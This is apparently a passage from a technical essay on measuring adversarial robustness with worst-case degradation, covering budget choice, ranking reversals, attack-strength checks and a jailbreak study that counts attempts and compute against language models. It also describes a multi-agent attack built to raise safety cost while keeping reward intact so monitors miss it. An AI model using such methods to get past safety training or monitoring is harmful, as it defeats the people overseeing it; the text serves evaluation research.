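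Worst-case degradation also exposes a failure that an average dilutes. In the forecasting benchmark, DLinear's error on the Beijing data rises by a factor of 1.206 on average over the eight faults, but by 1.628 under the worst of them. System C has an average change of −17 over its four budgets. If the evaluator tested ten more budgets at which C scores 84, the average would shrink to about −9, but $W$ would remain at −50. The worst case matters when attackers can choose, because they choose "the most effective attack, not a random attack", as Goodfellow puts it.

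$W$ doesn't require weighting the budgets, a third advantage, which is why it is stable in that example. Any average over budgets requires a judgement about how much each one counts, even if all count equally. Windmann and colleagues gave all severities the same probability, then repeated the analysis with more weight on mild faults to see what depended on that choice. Avoiding this judgement is reasonable when nobody knows how often attacks of each strength will occur. $W$ doesn't avoid it entirely, since a budget left out of the set has no weight.

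These advantages hold under fairly specific circumstances. The attacker must be able to choose freely among the budgets tested, and the system must be one that could really face each of them, since a single unrealistic budget can determine the result. The attacks must be strong enough for the measured losses to be close to the true ones. When $W$ is used to compare systems, their clean scores should be close together, and the largest budget should leave some of them well above the floor. The minimum adds most when the budgets are not nested, or when it covers several kinds of attack or fault that have no natural order, because no one can then predict where the worst result will be. For nested budgets and a strong attack, the clean score and the score at the largest budget take up hardly more space than $W$ and include all its information, and they also show that system D ended at 10 and system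 A at 40.

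## Choosing which budgets to test

When budgets are nested and the attack is strong, worst-case degradation is the change in score at the largest budget tested, so the choice of that budget largely determines the result. Systems A and B in the previous section both have a $W$ of −50 over budgets 1 to 4. If testing stops at budget 3, $W$ is still −50 for B but only −6 for A, whose scores up to that point are 90, 88, 86 and 84.

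Leaving out budgets can only flatter a system. A minimum over fewer numbers is never lower, so if every budget in $\mathcal{B}_1$ also belongs to $\mathcal{B}_2$, then

$$W(\mathcal{B}_2) \le W(\mathcal{B}_1).$$

This holds for any attack, whether or not the budgets are nested. Two published values of $W$ are therefore comparable only if both evaluations covered the same range of budgets in the same units. Little worst-case degradation over a short range is weak evidence of robustness.

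### Setting the largest budget

The best basis for choosing the largest budget is a limit on the real attacker. If a chatbot's operator closes an account after 20 refused requests, and an attacker could plausibly open five accounts, the largest budget is 100 attempts. If an attacker has to break into each robot in a team separately, the largest budget is the number they could reach before someone noticed. For a tampered sensor, it is the largest error that would pass the system's plausibility checks. An evaluator can write down such a limit, and others can dispute it, before anyone runs an attack.

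Changes to images rarely have a limit of this kind, because someone who can alter part of a file can usually alter all of it. The budget instead reflects an assumption that the change is too small to affect the correct answer, and the data can show where that assumption fails. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, measured the distances between images of different classes in several data sets, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the closest pair is 0.88 apart in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, 0.27 apart in CIFAR-10, and 0.07 apart in a collection of German traffic signs. They conclude that a budget of 0.3 is reasonable for the digits but impossible for the traffic signs, because an attacker could turn some signs into genuine pictures of different ones.

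The conflict begins at half these distances. The midpoint between two images from different classes is within half the distance of both, and a classifier can give it only one label, so an attack with that budget can succeed on at least one of the two images. This happens at 0.035 for the traffic signs, or about 9/255, just above the standard CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255. For CIFAR-10, it happens at about 34/255.

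These figures are ceilings, not recommendations. They depend on the closest pair in a sample of 10,000 images, so a larger sample could only lower them, and a person may stop recognising an image long before it matches another one in the collection. There is also an absolute ceiling at 0.5, because every pixel value between 0 and 1 is within 0.5 of the middle, so an attacker with that budget can turn every image into the same grey square. With ten equally common classes, no classifier can then exceed 10% accuracy, and $W$ depends mostly on the clean score.

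The range should also extend past the budget that a defence was trained to resist. Risse and colleagues plotted robustness curves for models optimised for a budget of 0.1 on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. Both curves change slope at about 0.1. The researchers suggest that this could be a sign of overfitting, since training can achieve a low error at the chosen budget by moving the decision boundary just beyond that distance from the training examples. An evaluation that ends at 0.1 would miss any drop in robustness that starts there.

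### How one threshold can change the ranking

Many researchers used to test whatever budget was customary. Risse and colleagues examined 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three machine learning conferences in 2019 and 2020. Twelve reported results for a single budget, five for at least two, and five for an extensive range. Three of the five papers with an extensive range studied randomised smoothing, which produces a certified distance for each input anyway. Risse and colleagues knew of no published reasons for the customary values.

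They then compared five small CIFAR-10 classifiers at three budgets, all within the range that publications typically use (up to 10/255). They reported error rates, which the table below converts to robust accuracy.

| $\ell_\infty$ budget | Standard training | Adversarial training | Robust loss | Margin + adversarial training | Margins for several norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 40% | 62% | 57% | 58% | 46% |
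| 4/255 | 1% | 32% | 43% | 37% | 26% |
| 8/255 | 0% | 8% | 27% | 16% | 9% |

Among the four defended models, adversarial training has the lowest error at 1/255 (0.38) and the highest at 8/255 (0.92). Its last place is uncertain, because the gap to the next model is only one point and the attack was ordinary PGD with default settings. The reversal against the robust-loss model is much larger, with adversarial training's error 5 points lower at the smallest budget and 19 points higher at the largest.

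The change in $W$ can be computed without the clean accuracies, because they cancel when the same model is compared over two ranges of budgets. Raising the largest budget from 1/255 to 8/255 lowers $W$ by 54 points for adversarial training and by 30 for the robust loss. Some of the difference between the two drops may come from training, since the developers optimised these models for different budgets.

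A toy example in the same paper shows the reversal. Two classifiers separate two groups of points perfectly, one with a smooth boundary and the other with a winding one. The smooth boundary passes within $\varepsilon$ of half the points and stays more than $2\varepsilon$ from the rest. The winding boundary stays more than $\varepsilon$ from every point but comes within $2\varepsilon$ of them all. If the largest budget tested is $\varepsilon$, $W$ is −50 for the smooth boundary and 0 for the winding one. Raising that budget to $2\varepsilon$ leaves $W$ at −50 for the smooth boundary but lowers it to −100 for the winding one.

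Testing more budgets doesn't remove the problem in principle. Risse and colleagues proved that, for any two finite sets of budgets with no member in common, there are data and two classifiers such that one classifier has the lower error at every budget in the first set and the other has the lower error at every budget in the second. Their construction puts all the data on a line. A small version of it needs only seven examples:

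- Four examples with label 0 lie to the left of −4, two of them 1.5 away from that point and two 3.5 away.
- Three examples with label 1 lie to the right of +4, one of them 0.5 away from that point and two 2.5 away.

Classifier L changes its answer from 0 to 1 at −4, and classifier R changes it at +4, so both get all seven examples right. With a budget of up to 4, an attacker can push only label-0 examples across L's boundary and only label-1 examples across R's, because the others are more than 8 away. The two error counts can therefore rise independently, and the distances above make them overtake each other at every step:

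| Budget | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors of L | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Errors of R | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

An evaluator who tests budgets 1 and 3 finds L ahead at both, and L also has the better $W$, −2/7 against −3/7 for R. Testing budgets 2 and 4 instead puts R ahead at both, with a $W$ of −3/7 against −4/7 for L. Adding examples in the same alternating pattern extends the result to longer lists of budgets. This arrangement is artificial, and the proof shows only that such data can exist. How often rankings reverse in practice is an empirical question.

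### Reversals among thirty defences

In the largest recent test, Scionis and colleagues evaluated 30 defences under four norms. To see how stable the usual rankings are, they ranked the defences by accuracy under AutoAttack at ten budgets. Under $\ell_2$, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places as the budget varied. Under $\ell_\infty$, all ten ImageNet defences moved by at least two places.

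A defence can move five places in the ranking with only a small change in accuracy. At the usual $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5, five of the CIFAR-10 defences score between 64.2% and 65.8%. Each score comes from 1,000 images and has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so chance could reorder these five even if the budget stayed the same. Other reversals are too large to be explained by chance. One model trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks scores 71.1% at a budget of 0.5 and a model trained against three norms together scores 58.9%, but the second model overtakes the first at larger budgets.

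Under $\ell_\infty$, they observed only one pair of defences whose curves cross beyond the standard budget, two ImageNet models with 53.9% and 45.2% accuracy at 4/255. A single crossing can swap only two models, so if that count is complete, most rank changes among the ten ImageNet defences must happen below 4/255, where clean accuracy still strongly affects the order. Ending the range below the standard budget would therefore change their ranking by robust accuracy far more often than extending it beyond that budget.

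An evaluator can't carry over a budget range from one norm to another. For a linear classifier, changing the norm only stretches the curve along the budget axis, but Risse and colleagues show that the amount of stretch depends on the classifier's weights. Two classifiers' curves can therefore stretch by different amounts, and the paper gives an example in which two such curves cross under $\ell_2$ but not under $\ell_\infty$.

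### Spacing the budgets and fixing them in advance

Testing budgets below the largest shows where the loss occurs. If the budgets are not nested, any of them may cause the worst degradation.

When budgets are nested, the drop in score between neighbouring tested budgets shows whether they are close enough together. The true score at an untested budget must lie between the true scores at its two neighbours, so it can't differ from either by more than the drop between them. System A's score falls 44 points between budgets 3 and 4, so another test is most useful there if the budget can take values in between.

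Evenly spaced budgets often miss the range where accuracy falls fastest. The invented test set from the first section had ten images with smallest successful perturbations of 0, 1, 2, 3, 3, 5, 6, 9, 12 and 20, in units of 1/255. Clean accuracy is 90%. Tests at 5, 10, 15 and 20 give accuracies of 40%, 20%, 10% and 0%, so more than half of the clean accuracy is lost by the first test. Tests at 2, 3, 6 and 12 give 70%, 50%, 30% and 10%, which tracks the decline in steps of 20 percentage points with the same number of runs.

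The second grid takes its budgets from the distances themselves. For AutoAttack, Scionis and colleagues used nine percentiles of the distances that their other attacks had found for each model, plus the standard budget. This traces a single model's curve well, but each model gets its own grid and its own largest budget, so values of $W$ from such grids are not comparable. To compare models, the evaluator needs one grid for all of them. It could use percentiles of the distances pooled over all the models in a pilot run, or double the budget at each step. Doubling also works for ranges that extend from one attempt to thousands. Including the standard budget takes one extra run and lets readers compare the result with published ones.

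The evaluator should fix the grid of budgets before seeing the results. In the toy example with the smooth and winding boundaries, both $\varepsilon$ and $2\varepsilon$ would look like reasonable endpoints afterwards, but each favours a different classifier. Even honest evaluators tend to stop testing when the results look sensible, and what looks sensible depends on what they hoped to find. The opposite error is to keep adding budgets until one produces a bad score. If scores vary randomly between runs, the minimum of a longer list tends to be lower, even when the system is no worse at the added budgets.

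The plan should include the unit or norm, the largest budget and the reason for it, the budgets in between, and a rule for extending the range. For example, the rule might be to double the largest budget once if no attack lowers the score by more than two points. If the evaluator adds an unplanned test after seeing the results, the report can give $W$ separately for the planned and extended grids.

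### Budgets counted in attempts

Attacks on language models often have no useful measure of distance, since a harmful request can be completely reworded and still ask for the same thing. The attacker's budget is instead the number of attempts. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) measured how the success of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, grows with that number. It tested ten models with three kinds of attack: ready-made templates, prompts that a second language model rewrites after each refusal, and text found with the target's gradients. The main benchmark contains 200 harmful requests. The attacker had up to ten attempts at each, a separate model judged every answer, and the trial ended at the first success. The study repeated every configuration with ten seeds.

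Let $t_i$ be the number of the attempt on which trial $i$ first succeeds, or infinity if it never does. The risk at a budget of $\lambda$ attempts is the share of the $N$ trials that have succeeded by then:

$$R(\lambda) = \frac{\big|\{\,i : t_i \le \lambda\,\}\big|}{N}.$$

They recorded the attack success rate, $R(\lambda)$, at 0, 1, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 attempts. These budgets are nested, because a trial that succeeds within four attempts has also succeeded within six. The share of requests the model withstood, $1 - R(\lambda)$, is a score for which higher is better. It is 100% with no attempts, so $W$ is minus the attack success rate at the largest budget.

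With that baseline, a model that complies with every harmful request when asked plainly would have a $W$ of −100, as if attacks had broken it. An evaluator who wants to know what the attack adds should use the model's score on plain requests as the clean score. The compliant model then has a $W$ of zero because its score can't fall any further, so its clean score of 0% has to appear next to $W$.

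Attempts differ from most other budgets in having no natural end. With colour values between 0 and 1, an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 1 already allows every possible image, and an attacker can't compromise more agents than a team contains. But an attacker can always try again. If every attempt succeeds with the same probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

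$$1 - (1-p)^k,$$

which approaches 1 for any $p$ above zero. Take two invented models, one that fails on 1% of attempts and another that fails on 0.1%, with a clean score of 100% at zero attempts:

| Largest number of attempts | $W$ at 1% per attempt | $W$ at 0.1% per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −9.6 | −1.0 |
| 100 | −63.4 | −9.5 |
| 1,000 | −100.0 | −63.2 |
| 10,000 | −100.0 | −100.0 |

The second model is ten times as hard to break on each attempt. At a cap of 10 attempts the two differ by less than 9 points, at 100 by 54, and at 10,000 the difference has vanished. Without a cap, $W$ is undefined, because the score keeps falling towards zero without reaching it, so no budget gives the minimum. A report should therefore always give the cap with the figure, as in "−63 points within 100 attempts per request".

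Real attempts are not independent. An attacker who learns from refusals succeeds more often than the formula predicts. Some requests may never succeed however often the attacker repeats them, and the curve then levels off at the share of requests that can succeed. A cap on attempts set beyond that point makes little difference. An evaluator can only find out whether the curve levels off by testing budgets large enough to show it.

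### Budgets counted in compute

Some attempts take far more compute than others, so Ehghaghi and colleagues also plot risk against compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), the elementary calculations a computer performs. Passing $L$ tokens (pieces of text) through a model with $N$ parameters takes about $2NL$ FLOPs. A backward pass, which is needed for gradients, takes about twice as many. The total includes FLOPs used by the target model, any model that helps write prompts, and the judge.

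On the version of the language model Tulu 3 without instruction or safety training, all three attacks succeed on every request within ten attempts, so $W$ is −100 for each. But to reach a 50% success rate, the template attack needs an average of 9.2 trillion FLOPs per request, while the gradient attack needs 59.3 trillion. Between the 0.5 and 7 billion parameter versions of Qwen2.5, the compute needed for 50% success rises about twentyfold for the gradient attack but only 2.8 times for the template attack.

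That last figure depends partly on what the total includes. The judge has eight billion parameters and reads long inputs, so by the paper's formula it accounts for nearly all the compute when templates are used against the smallest model. An attacker who can recognise a successful answer by reading it doesn't need to run a judge. Anyone who sets a compute budget has to decide which models' compute to count, and should report that decision with the cap.

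The horizontal axis of these plots also shows the average compute used rather than a limit. Because trials stop at the first success, a weak model uses less compute over ten permitted attempts than a strong one, so the curves end at different amounts of compute. To compare values of $W$, an evaluator would have to choose an amount that every curve reaches and read the scores there.

The choice of compute cap can change which model looks more robust. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared Qwen3-4B with a version that had received extra safety training, using the attack in which a second model rewrites the prompts. At low compute, the attack succeeds on fewer requests to the original model. At higher compute the order reverses, and after ten attempts the attack has succeeded on 98% of requests to the original and 75% of requests to the safety-trained version. The safety training therefore improves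 $W$ by 23 points at ten attempts, but would look harmful under a low enough compute cap.

They also report the compute needed for 50% success as a summary, and record it as infinite if the attack doesn't reach that rate within ten attempts. One partly trained version of Tulu 3 barely reaches 50% under the template attack, at the last budget tested, so its value is 52.4 trillion FLOPs. The same model reaches only 31% under the gradient attack, so its value there is infinite. If the evaluation had stopped at eight attempts, the value for the template attack would probably have been infinite too.

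In another test, they prepared the attack on a small open model and then used it against Qwen3-8B. The attack's success rate rose quickly, then levelled off, and was 15% after ten attempts. They infer that the quality of the transferred text and the target's robustness set this ceiling, and that more compute would not raise it. The flat curve supports that inference for this attack, though ten attempts is a short range for predicting the success rate after a hundred.

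### Two limits at once

Some attackers have two budgets at once. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Jiang and Kong, 2026) studied teams of agents trained to complete a task while avoiding unsafe behaviour. The two budgets were the number of agents whose observations the attacker distorts, $m$, and the largest change to any observed value, $\varepsilon$. The paper measured the team's reward and its safety cost, which is a total of unsafe behaviour.

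In one task, six agents control simulated robotic hands that turn an object. The table shows the safety cost for teams trained with four methods at an $\varepsilon$ of 0.06. Each value under attack is the highest average among six attacks.

| Training method | No attack | 1 agent | 2 agents | 3 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACPO | 66.1 | 106.5 | 126.4 | 129.8 |
| MAPPO-Lag | 0.0 | 8.3 | 10.7 | 21.4 |
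| WCMASAC | 7.2 | 13.2 | 21.5 | 26.3 |
| HASAC-Lag | 26.9 | 41.4 | 43.1 | 50.1 |

For a cost, the worst case is the largest increase, which all four methods reach with three compromised agents. MACPO's cost rises by 63.7, of which 40.4 comes with the first compromised agent, while half of MAPPO-Lag's increase of 21.4 comes with the third. The spreads are wide (129.8 ± 41.5 for MACPO with three compromised agents), so MACPO's small rise from two compromised agents to three could be due to chance.

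The choice of score matters even more than the choice of budget here. The attack that raises MAPPO-Lag's safety cost from 0 to 21.4 also raises the team's reward slightly, from 618.7 to 626.6. It was designed to leave the reward intact so that anyone monitoring the reward would not notice the attack. An evaluator who computed $W$ from the reward under this attack would get +7.9 and miss the increase in safety cost.

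Zhu and colleagues also varied $\varepsilon$. With two or three compromised agents, their attacks did the most harm at around 0.06. A larger budget allows every perturbation that a smaller one does, so any decline at larger values must come from the attack's search or from random variation. Taking the worst result over the grid captures harm that testing only the largest budget would miss.

The compromised agents were chosen at random, which makes the results milder than a true worst case. A team of six contains 20 groups of three, and an attacker who can choose would pick the most damaging one. If the budget is meant to be "any three agents", the evaluator should test all 20 groups, or at least search among them for the most damaging one.

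Their theoretical analysis gives an upper bound on the added safety cost that grows with $m^2\varepsilon$. Doubling the number of compromised agents, $m$, quadruples the bound, while doubling the perturbation, $\varepsilon$, only doubles it. Actual harm can grow much more slowly than the bound. In the table, going from one compromised agent to three multiplies the added cost by between 1.6 and 3.2, while the bound grows by a factor of 9. The bound is a reason to test several values of $m$, but it can't replace the tests.

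A minimum over a two-dimensional grid discards more than a minimum over a curve. The next table returns to a score for which higher is better and shows two invented teams, E and F, both with a clean score of 90:

| Compromised agents | E, small $\varepsilon$ | E, medium $\varepsilon$ | E, large $\varepsilon$ | F, small $\varepsilon$ | F, medium $\varepsilon$ | F, large $\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
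| 1 | 88 | 87 | 85 | 88 | 60 | 42 |
| 2 | 86 | 84 | 80 | 87 | 55 | 41 |
| 3 | 45 | 42 | 40 | 85 | 50 | 40 |

Both teams have a $W$ of −50, reached when the attacker controls three agents and $\varepsilon$ is large. Team E degrades little until the attacker controls a third agent, so its operator should make the agents harder to take over. Team F fails when a single agent receives badly distorted observations, so its operator should check the sensor readings. Reporting the worst change for each number of agents distinguishes the teams, with −5, −10 and −50 for E and −48, −49 and −50 for F. Reporting only the budget of the worst result doesn't, since it is the same for both.

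The attacker may also be unable to use the budget at the corner of the grid. Someone with limited time might distort one agent's observations heavily or three agents' observations slightly, but not three heavily. The largest realistic budgets are then one agent with a large $\varepsilon$, two with a medium one and three with a small one. None of these contains another, so the minimum has to cover all three. $W$ is then −45 for E, from three slightly distorted agents, and −48 for F, from one heavily distorted agent.

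## Checking that the attacks are strong enough

A small worst-case degradation $W$ can mean that a system withstands attack or that the attack was too weak to do much harm, and the results look the same either way. *Evaluating the Evaluators* shows that an attack's strength can depend heavily on which software library implements it. It summarises AttackBench, a project that ran 102 attacks on nine image classifiers and scored each attack on a scale where 100% means matching the best combined result of all the attacks. APGD, the improved PGD that AutoAttack uses, scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in one library and 26% in another. Such gaps often came from details like the number of restarts or the choice of loss function.

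Most of the standard checks come from *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, the 2019 guidelines by Nicholas Carlini and eight co-authors. Each item on their checklist would have exposed a flaw in several evaluations they knew were broken. But they call the list "neither necessary nor sufficient", because a useless defence could pass every check and some of the strongest defences fail at least one. Three of the checks need only the robustness curve and some extra computing time.

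### Three checks on the curve

When budgets are nested, the score should not rise as the budget grows, so a rise is a warning. This is the first thing to check because it takes no extra runs. The guidelines call for the attack's success rate to increase strictly with the budget, which is slightly too demanding, because the true accuracy can be the same at two budgets. In the invented test set of ten images, for example, no smallest successful perturbation lies between 6/255 and 9/255, so the true accuracy is 30% at both 6/255 and 8/255.

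Next, a large enough budget should bring the score to its floor. An attacker who may change an image without limit can replace it with a picture of something else, so a classifier's accuracy should reach zero. If accuracy levels off at 15%, the attack is failing on images that are easy to attack, and it is probably failing at smaller budgets too. The evaluator has to know the floor, because a classifier that always answers "cat" will stay at 10% under any attack if 10% of the test images are cats. An unlimited attack on an agent's observations should lower its reward at least to that of an agent that receives no information about its surroundings.

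Finally, more search effort should hardly change the result. The guidelines suggest doubling the iterations and checking whether the attack succeeds more often. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, gradient-based attacks generally converge within 100 or 1,000 iterations, while gradient-free attacks may need more than 100,000 queries. There are exceptions, including one that took a million gradient steps. The guidelines also recommend trying at least ten random starting points.

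Doubling the effort shows only whether an attack has stopped improving. An attack that is stuck will give the same result after 100 steps and after 10,000. This often happens because of gradient masking, where a defence makes the gradients useless for finding the model's wrong answers but doesn't remove them. To detect it, the evaluator can run an attack that doesn't use gradients and compare the two image by image. An attacker who knows the whole model can do everything an outsider can, so there should be very few images that only the gradient-free attack breaks. Even random guessing is a useful comparison, and the guidelines suggest trying a few hundred thousand random perturbations on each of about a hundred images. They also recommend testing any new attack on a model that is known to be breakable. This test would also catch a faulty implementation of an old attack.

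None of this replaces an attack designed for the particular defence. If a defence cleans up images with a step that has no useful gradient, for example, the attacker can replace that step with a smooth approximation when computing gradients.

Since 2019, researchers have made these checks easier and added new ones. AutoAttack is a standard set of attacks that needs no tuning, and a later variant adjusts its settings automatically. Both reduce the risk of a badly configured attack, but neither measures how far the result is from the worst case. AttackBench added a way to estimate that distance, and recent work on vision encoders found a warning sign in the output of short attacks.

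### Why a curve can dip and recover

System C, one of the invented examples, scores 90 without an attack and 40, 85, 84 and 83 at budgets 1 to 4. If the budgets are nested, an attack that lowered its score by 50 points at budget 1 should not lower it by only 5 at budget 2.

The simplest explanation is that the attack always uses its whole budget. The fast gradient sign method, for instance, changes every colour value by exactly the budget $\varepsilon$. Suppose that, along the attack's direction, a model gives wrong answers only at distances between 0.8 and 1.5. With a budget of 1, the attack succeeds because it tests distance 1. With a budget of 2, it fails because it tests only distance 2, where the model is right again.

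Attacks that take many steps can fail in the same way if their step size grows with the budget. If the step size stays fixed, the number of steps an attack needs is roughly proportional to the distance allowed, so a step count that was enough at budget 1 may be too low at budget 4. The larger region also contains more places where the search can get stuck.

### Carrying successes forward

An evaluator can correct such a curve without running another attack. If the budgets are nested, it is enough to replace the score at each budget with the lowest score found there or at any smaller nonzero budget:

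$$\tilde S(b_j) = \min_{i \le j} S(b_i).$$

| System C | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | $W$ | Normalised area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As measured | 90 | 40 | 85 | 84 | 83 | −50 | 73.9 |
| Corrected | 90 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | −50 | 46.3 |

$W$ stays at −50 because it already uses the lowest score at any nonzero budget, and the correction only copies that score to larger budgets. The normalised area (the area under the curve divided by the width of the budget range) falls by more than a third. An evaluator who ranked systems by uncorrected area would reward C for the attack's failure at budgets 2 to 4.

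When the score is accuracy, a more thorough version works on each input separately. Once an attack breaks an input, the evaluator counts that input as broken at every larger budget. Suppose C's scores come from 100 inputs, and the attack breaks 50 of the 90 correct ones at budget 1 but only 5, 6 and 7 of them at the three larger budgets. If all the later losses are among the first 50, the corrected score remains 40. If the later losses overlap neither with the first 50 nor with each other, the attack has broken 68 inputs in total, so the score at budget 4 is 22 and $W$ is −68. This version can therefore change $W$, and it requires only a record of which inputs failed at each budget.

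Both corrections are wrong if a larger budget doesn't include the smaller perturbations, as when a perturbation must have an exact size. For example, a heating controller's temperature sensor might read exactly 1, 2, 3 or 4 degrees too high. The controller might fail at 1 degree but detect a larger error and switch to a backup sensor. Its recovery at 2 degrees would then be real, and carrying the failure forward from 1 degree would report harm that doesn't happen. The corrections are also wrong for attacks on "exactly three" agents.

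The system and the inputs must also be the same at every budget. If the evaluator retrained the model or drew a new test sample for each budget, a failure at budget 1 would not guarantee one at budget 2. Randomness in the system's answers is also a problem, because the correction copies one unlucky run to every larger budget.

Even when the correction is allowed, it doesn't fix the attack. System C's corrected score of 40 at budget 4 comes from perturbations that fit within budget 1, and a competent attack with four times the budget would probably do more damage.

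### How close an attack comes to the best known result

AttackBench compares each attack with the combined results of a whole pool of attacks. Scionis and colleagues set out the calculation for minimum-perturbation attacks. Each attack in the pool runs on every image with the same limit on queries, and the evaluator keeps the smallest successful perturbation it finds. For each image $x$, the next step is to take the smallest distance that any attack $a$ in the pool $\mathcal{A}$ has found:

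$$d_*(x) = \min_{a \in \mathcal{A}} d_a(x).$$

The robustness curve built from these distances is the attack frontier. It is the lowest curve that the pool can produce, and $\varepsilon_{\min}$ is the budget at which it reaches zero. Let $A_a$ be the area under the curve of attack $a$ from zero to $\varepsilon_{\min}$, $A_*$ the area under the frontier over the same range, and $R(0)$ the clean accuracy. The Attack Optimality Index is

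$$\text{AOI}(a) = \frac{R(0)\,\varepsilon_{\min} - A_a}{R(0)\,\varepsilon_{\min} - A_*}.$$

An attack that never succeeded would produce a flat line at the clean accuracy, and $R(0)\,\varepsilon_{\min}$ is the area under that line. The numerator is therefore the area that this attack removes, and the denominator is the area that the whole pool removes. An attack that matches the frontier everywhere scores 1.

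In the invented test set, the smallest successful perturbations are 0, 1, 2, 3, 3, 5, 6, 9, 12 and 20 (in units of 1/255). The attack from the opening section finds 11 instead of 6 and 18 instead of 12. A second attack gets those two right but finds 4 for one of the 3s and 7 for the 5. Taking the smaller of the two distances for each image recovers all ten true values.

The area under such a curve is the average distance, because each image adds a tenth to the height until the budget reaches its distance. The averages are 6.1 for the frontier, 7.2 for the first attack and 6.4 for the second. The clean accuracy is 0.9 and the frontier reaches zero at 20, so the area under the flat line is 0.9 × 20 = 18. The first attack scores (18 − 7.2)/(18 − 6.1), or 91%, and the second scores 97%.

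The first attack understates the drop at 8/255 by 10 points, despite its score of 91%. The index averages the error over the whole curve, while $W$ may depend on the part where the error is largest.

The index also depends on which attacks are in the pool. If the first attack were the only one, it would define the frontier and score 100%. Adding the second attack lowers the first attack's score to 91%. A high index means that an attack is nearly as good as all the tested alternatives combined, but the frontier may still be far above the true curve.

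Scionis and colleagues used the index to choose sets of attacks. Their procedure repeatedly gives more queries to whichever attack raises the average index most per added query. They built the sets using 17 defences and tested them on 13 others. The table gives the results for those 13, with the AutoAttack averages calculated from the published scores of the individual models.

| Norm | AutoAttack, mean index | 12,000-query set, mean index | AutoAttack, lowest | 12,000-query set, lowest |
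|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_1$ | 97.8% | 98.9% | 96.3% | 98.3% |
| $\ell_2$ | 97.1% | 99.6% | 93.7% | 98.4% |
| $\ell_\infty$ | 99.2% | 99.6% | 98.3% | 99.1% |

Both approaches come close to the frontier, though AutoAttack's scores are approximate because its curves are interpolated. Comparing accuracy at the standard budgets avoids that problem and is more relevant to $W$. At those budgets, the 12,000-query sets give lower accuracy than AutoAttack by an average of 1.5 points under $\ell_2$ and 0.6 under $\ell_1$, while AutoAttack gives lower accuracy by 0.2 points under $\ell_\infty$. The largest gap among the 13 defences is for an ImageNet model under $\ell_2$, which has 20.3% accuracy under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the new set. Using AutoAttack alone would make $W$ understate that model's degradation by nearly five points.

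All the attacks in this pool use gradients, so a defence that masks its gradients could defeat all of them. That would raise the frontier and leave every index close to 100%. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that their pool doesn't evaluate such defences faithfully. They suggest adding gradient-free attacks, which the method allows because it needs only a distance for each image.

More queries can only lower a curve built from the smallest distances found, so a test with few queries is sometimes enough to reject a model. In one comparison, a candidate's curve after 4,000 queries was already below an established model's curve after 12,000. Scionis and colleagues conclude that the candidate can be rejected without running the other 8,000. This assumes that the established model's curve is close to the true one, since a stronger attack might lower it too.

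### Ten steps or two hundred

Search effort can matter a great deal, as Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*. They tested 42 pretrained vision encoders, which turn images into lists of features that other software can use. They trained a simple classifier on top of each encoder and attacked it with PGD on the same 994 images. They kept the perturbation budget at 0.25 under the $\ell_2$ norm and changed only the search effort, from 10 steps to 200, with five starts at each of two step sizes.

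Survival here is the share of initially correct images on which the right class still scored higher than the class that was its closest rival before the attack. When the attack was increased from 10 to 200 steps, survival fell by at least 20 points for 17 of the 42 encoders. It fell from 60.1% to 8.4% for ViT-B/16, but by only 2.0 points for DINO ViT-S/16. ViT-B/16's relative loss thus rose from about 40% to about 92% with no change in the model or the attack budget.

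The ten-step results barely predicted which encoders would collapse. The rank correlation between survival after ten steps and the later loss was −0.006, where 0 means no relation and 1 or −1 means a perfect one. An evaluator who ran ten steps and then checked only the encoders with suspicious scores would have been no more likely to find the fragile ones than by picking encoders at random.

A different number from the same ten-step attack did predict the loss. The margin is the amount by which the model's score for the right class exceeds its score for the rival. Let $D_1$ be the drop in margin after a single step of full size, $D_{10}$ the drop after the ten-step attack, and $L$ the largest drop that a linear approximation of the model predicts within the budget. Huang and colleagues define drift as

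$$\rho_{10} = \frac{D_{10} - D_1}{L}.$$

In an invented example, two images both start with a margin of 2.5 and have an $L$ of 2. The ten-step attack lowers both margins by 2.1, so both images survive with a margin of 0.4. The single step had already lowered the first image's margin by 1.9, so that image's drift is 0.1. It had lowered the second image's margin by only 0.5, so the drift there is 0.8. Most of the damage to the second image came from searching beyond the first step, and further searching may well lower its margin more.

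In one encoder, the researchers tested this by comparing images with similar starting margins and similar ten-step drops, relative to $L$. Of the images resembling the first example, 91.7% survived 200 steps, compared with 33.3% of those resembling the second. Across all 42 encoders, the median drift after ten steps had a rank correlation of 0.811 with the later loss.

This helps when long attacks take too much computing time to run on every model. In this study, going from 10 to 200 steps raised GPU time from 2.15 to 41.03 hours. If an evaluator can run the long attack on only 11 encoders, choosing those with the highest drift finds 11 of the 17 fragile ones. Choosing those with the highest ten-step survival finds 5, and choosing at random would find between 4 and 5 on average.

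Even 200 steps were not always enough. In a check on five encoders, Huang and colleagues looked at images that had survived 200 steps despite a high drift and a weak first step. After 500 steps, 79 of these 283 images failed, compared with none of the 478 images with low drift and an effective first step. The ranking of encoders by total loss was almost the same at 200 and 500 steps, but the scores can still change when the ranking doesn't. By contrast, four encoders trained for robustness lost nothing between 10 and 200 steps. Their margins were much larger relative to $L$ than those of comparable ordinary encoders, so this budget may have been too small to reveal a difference.

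### When a rising score is real

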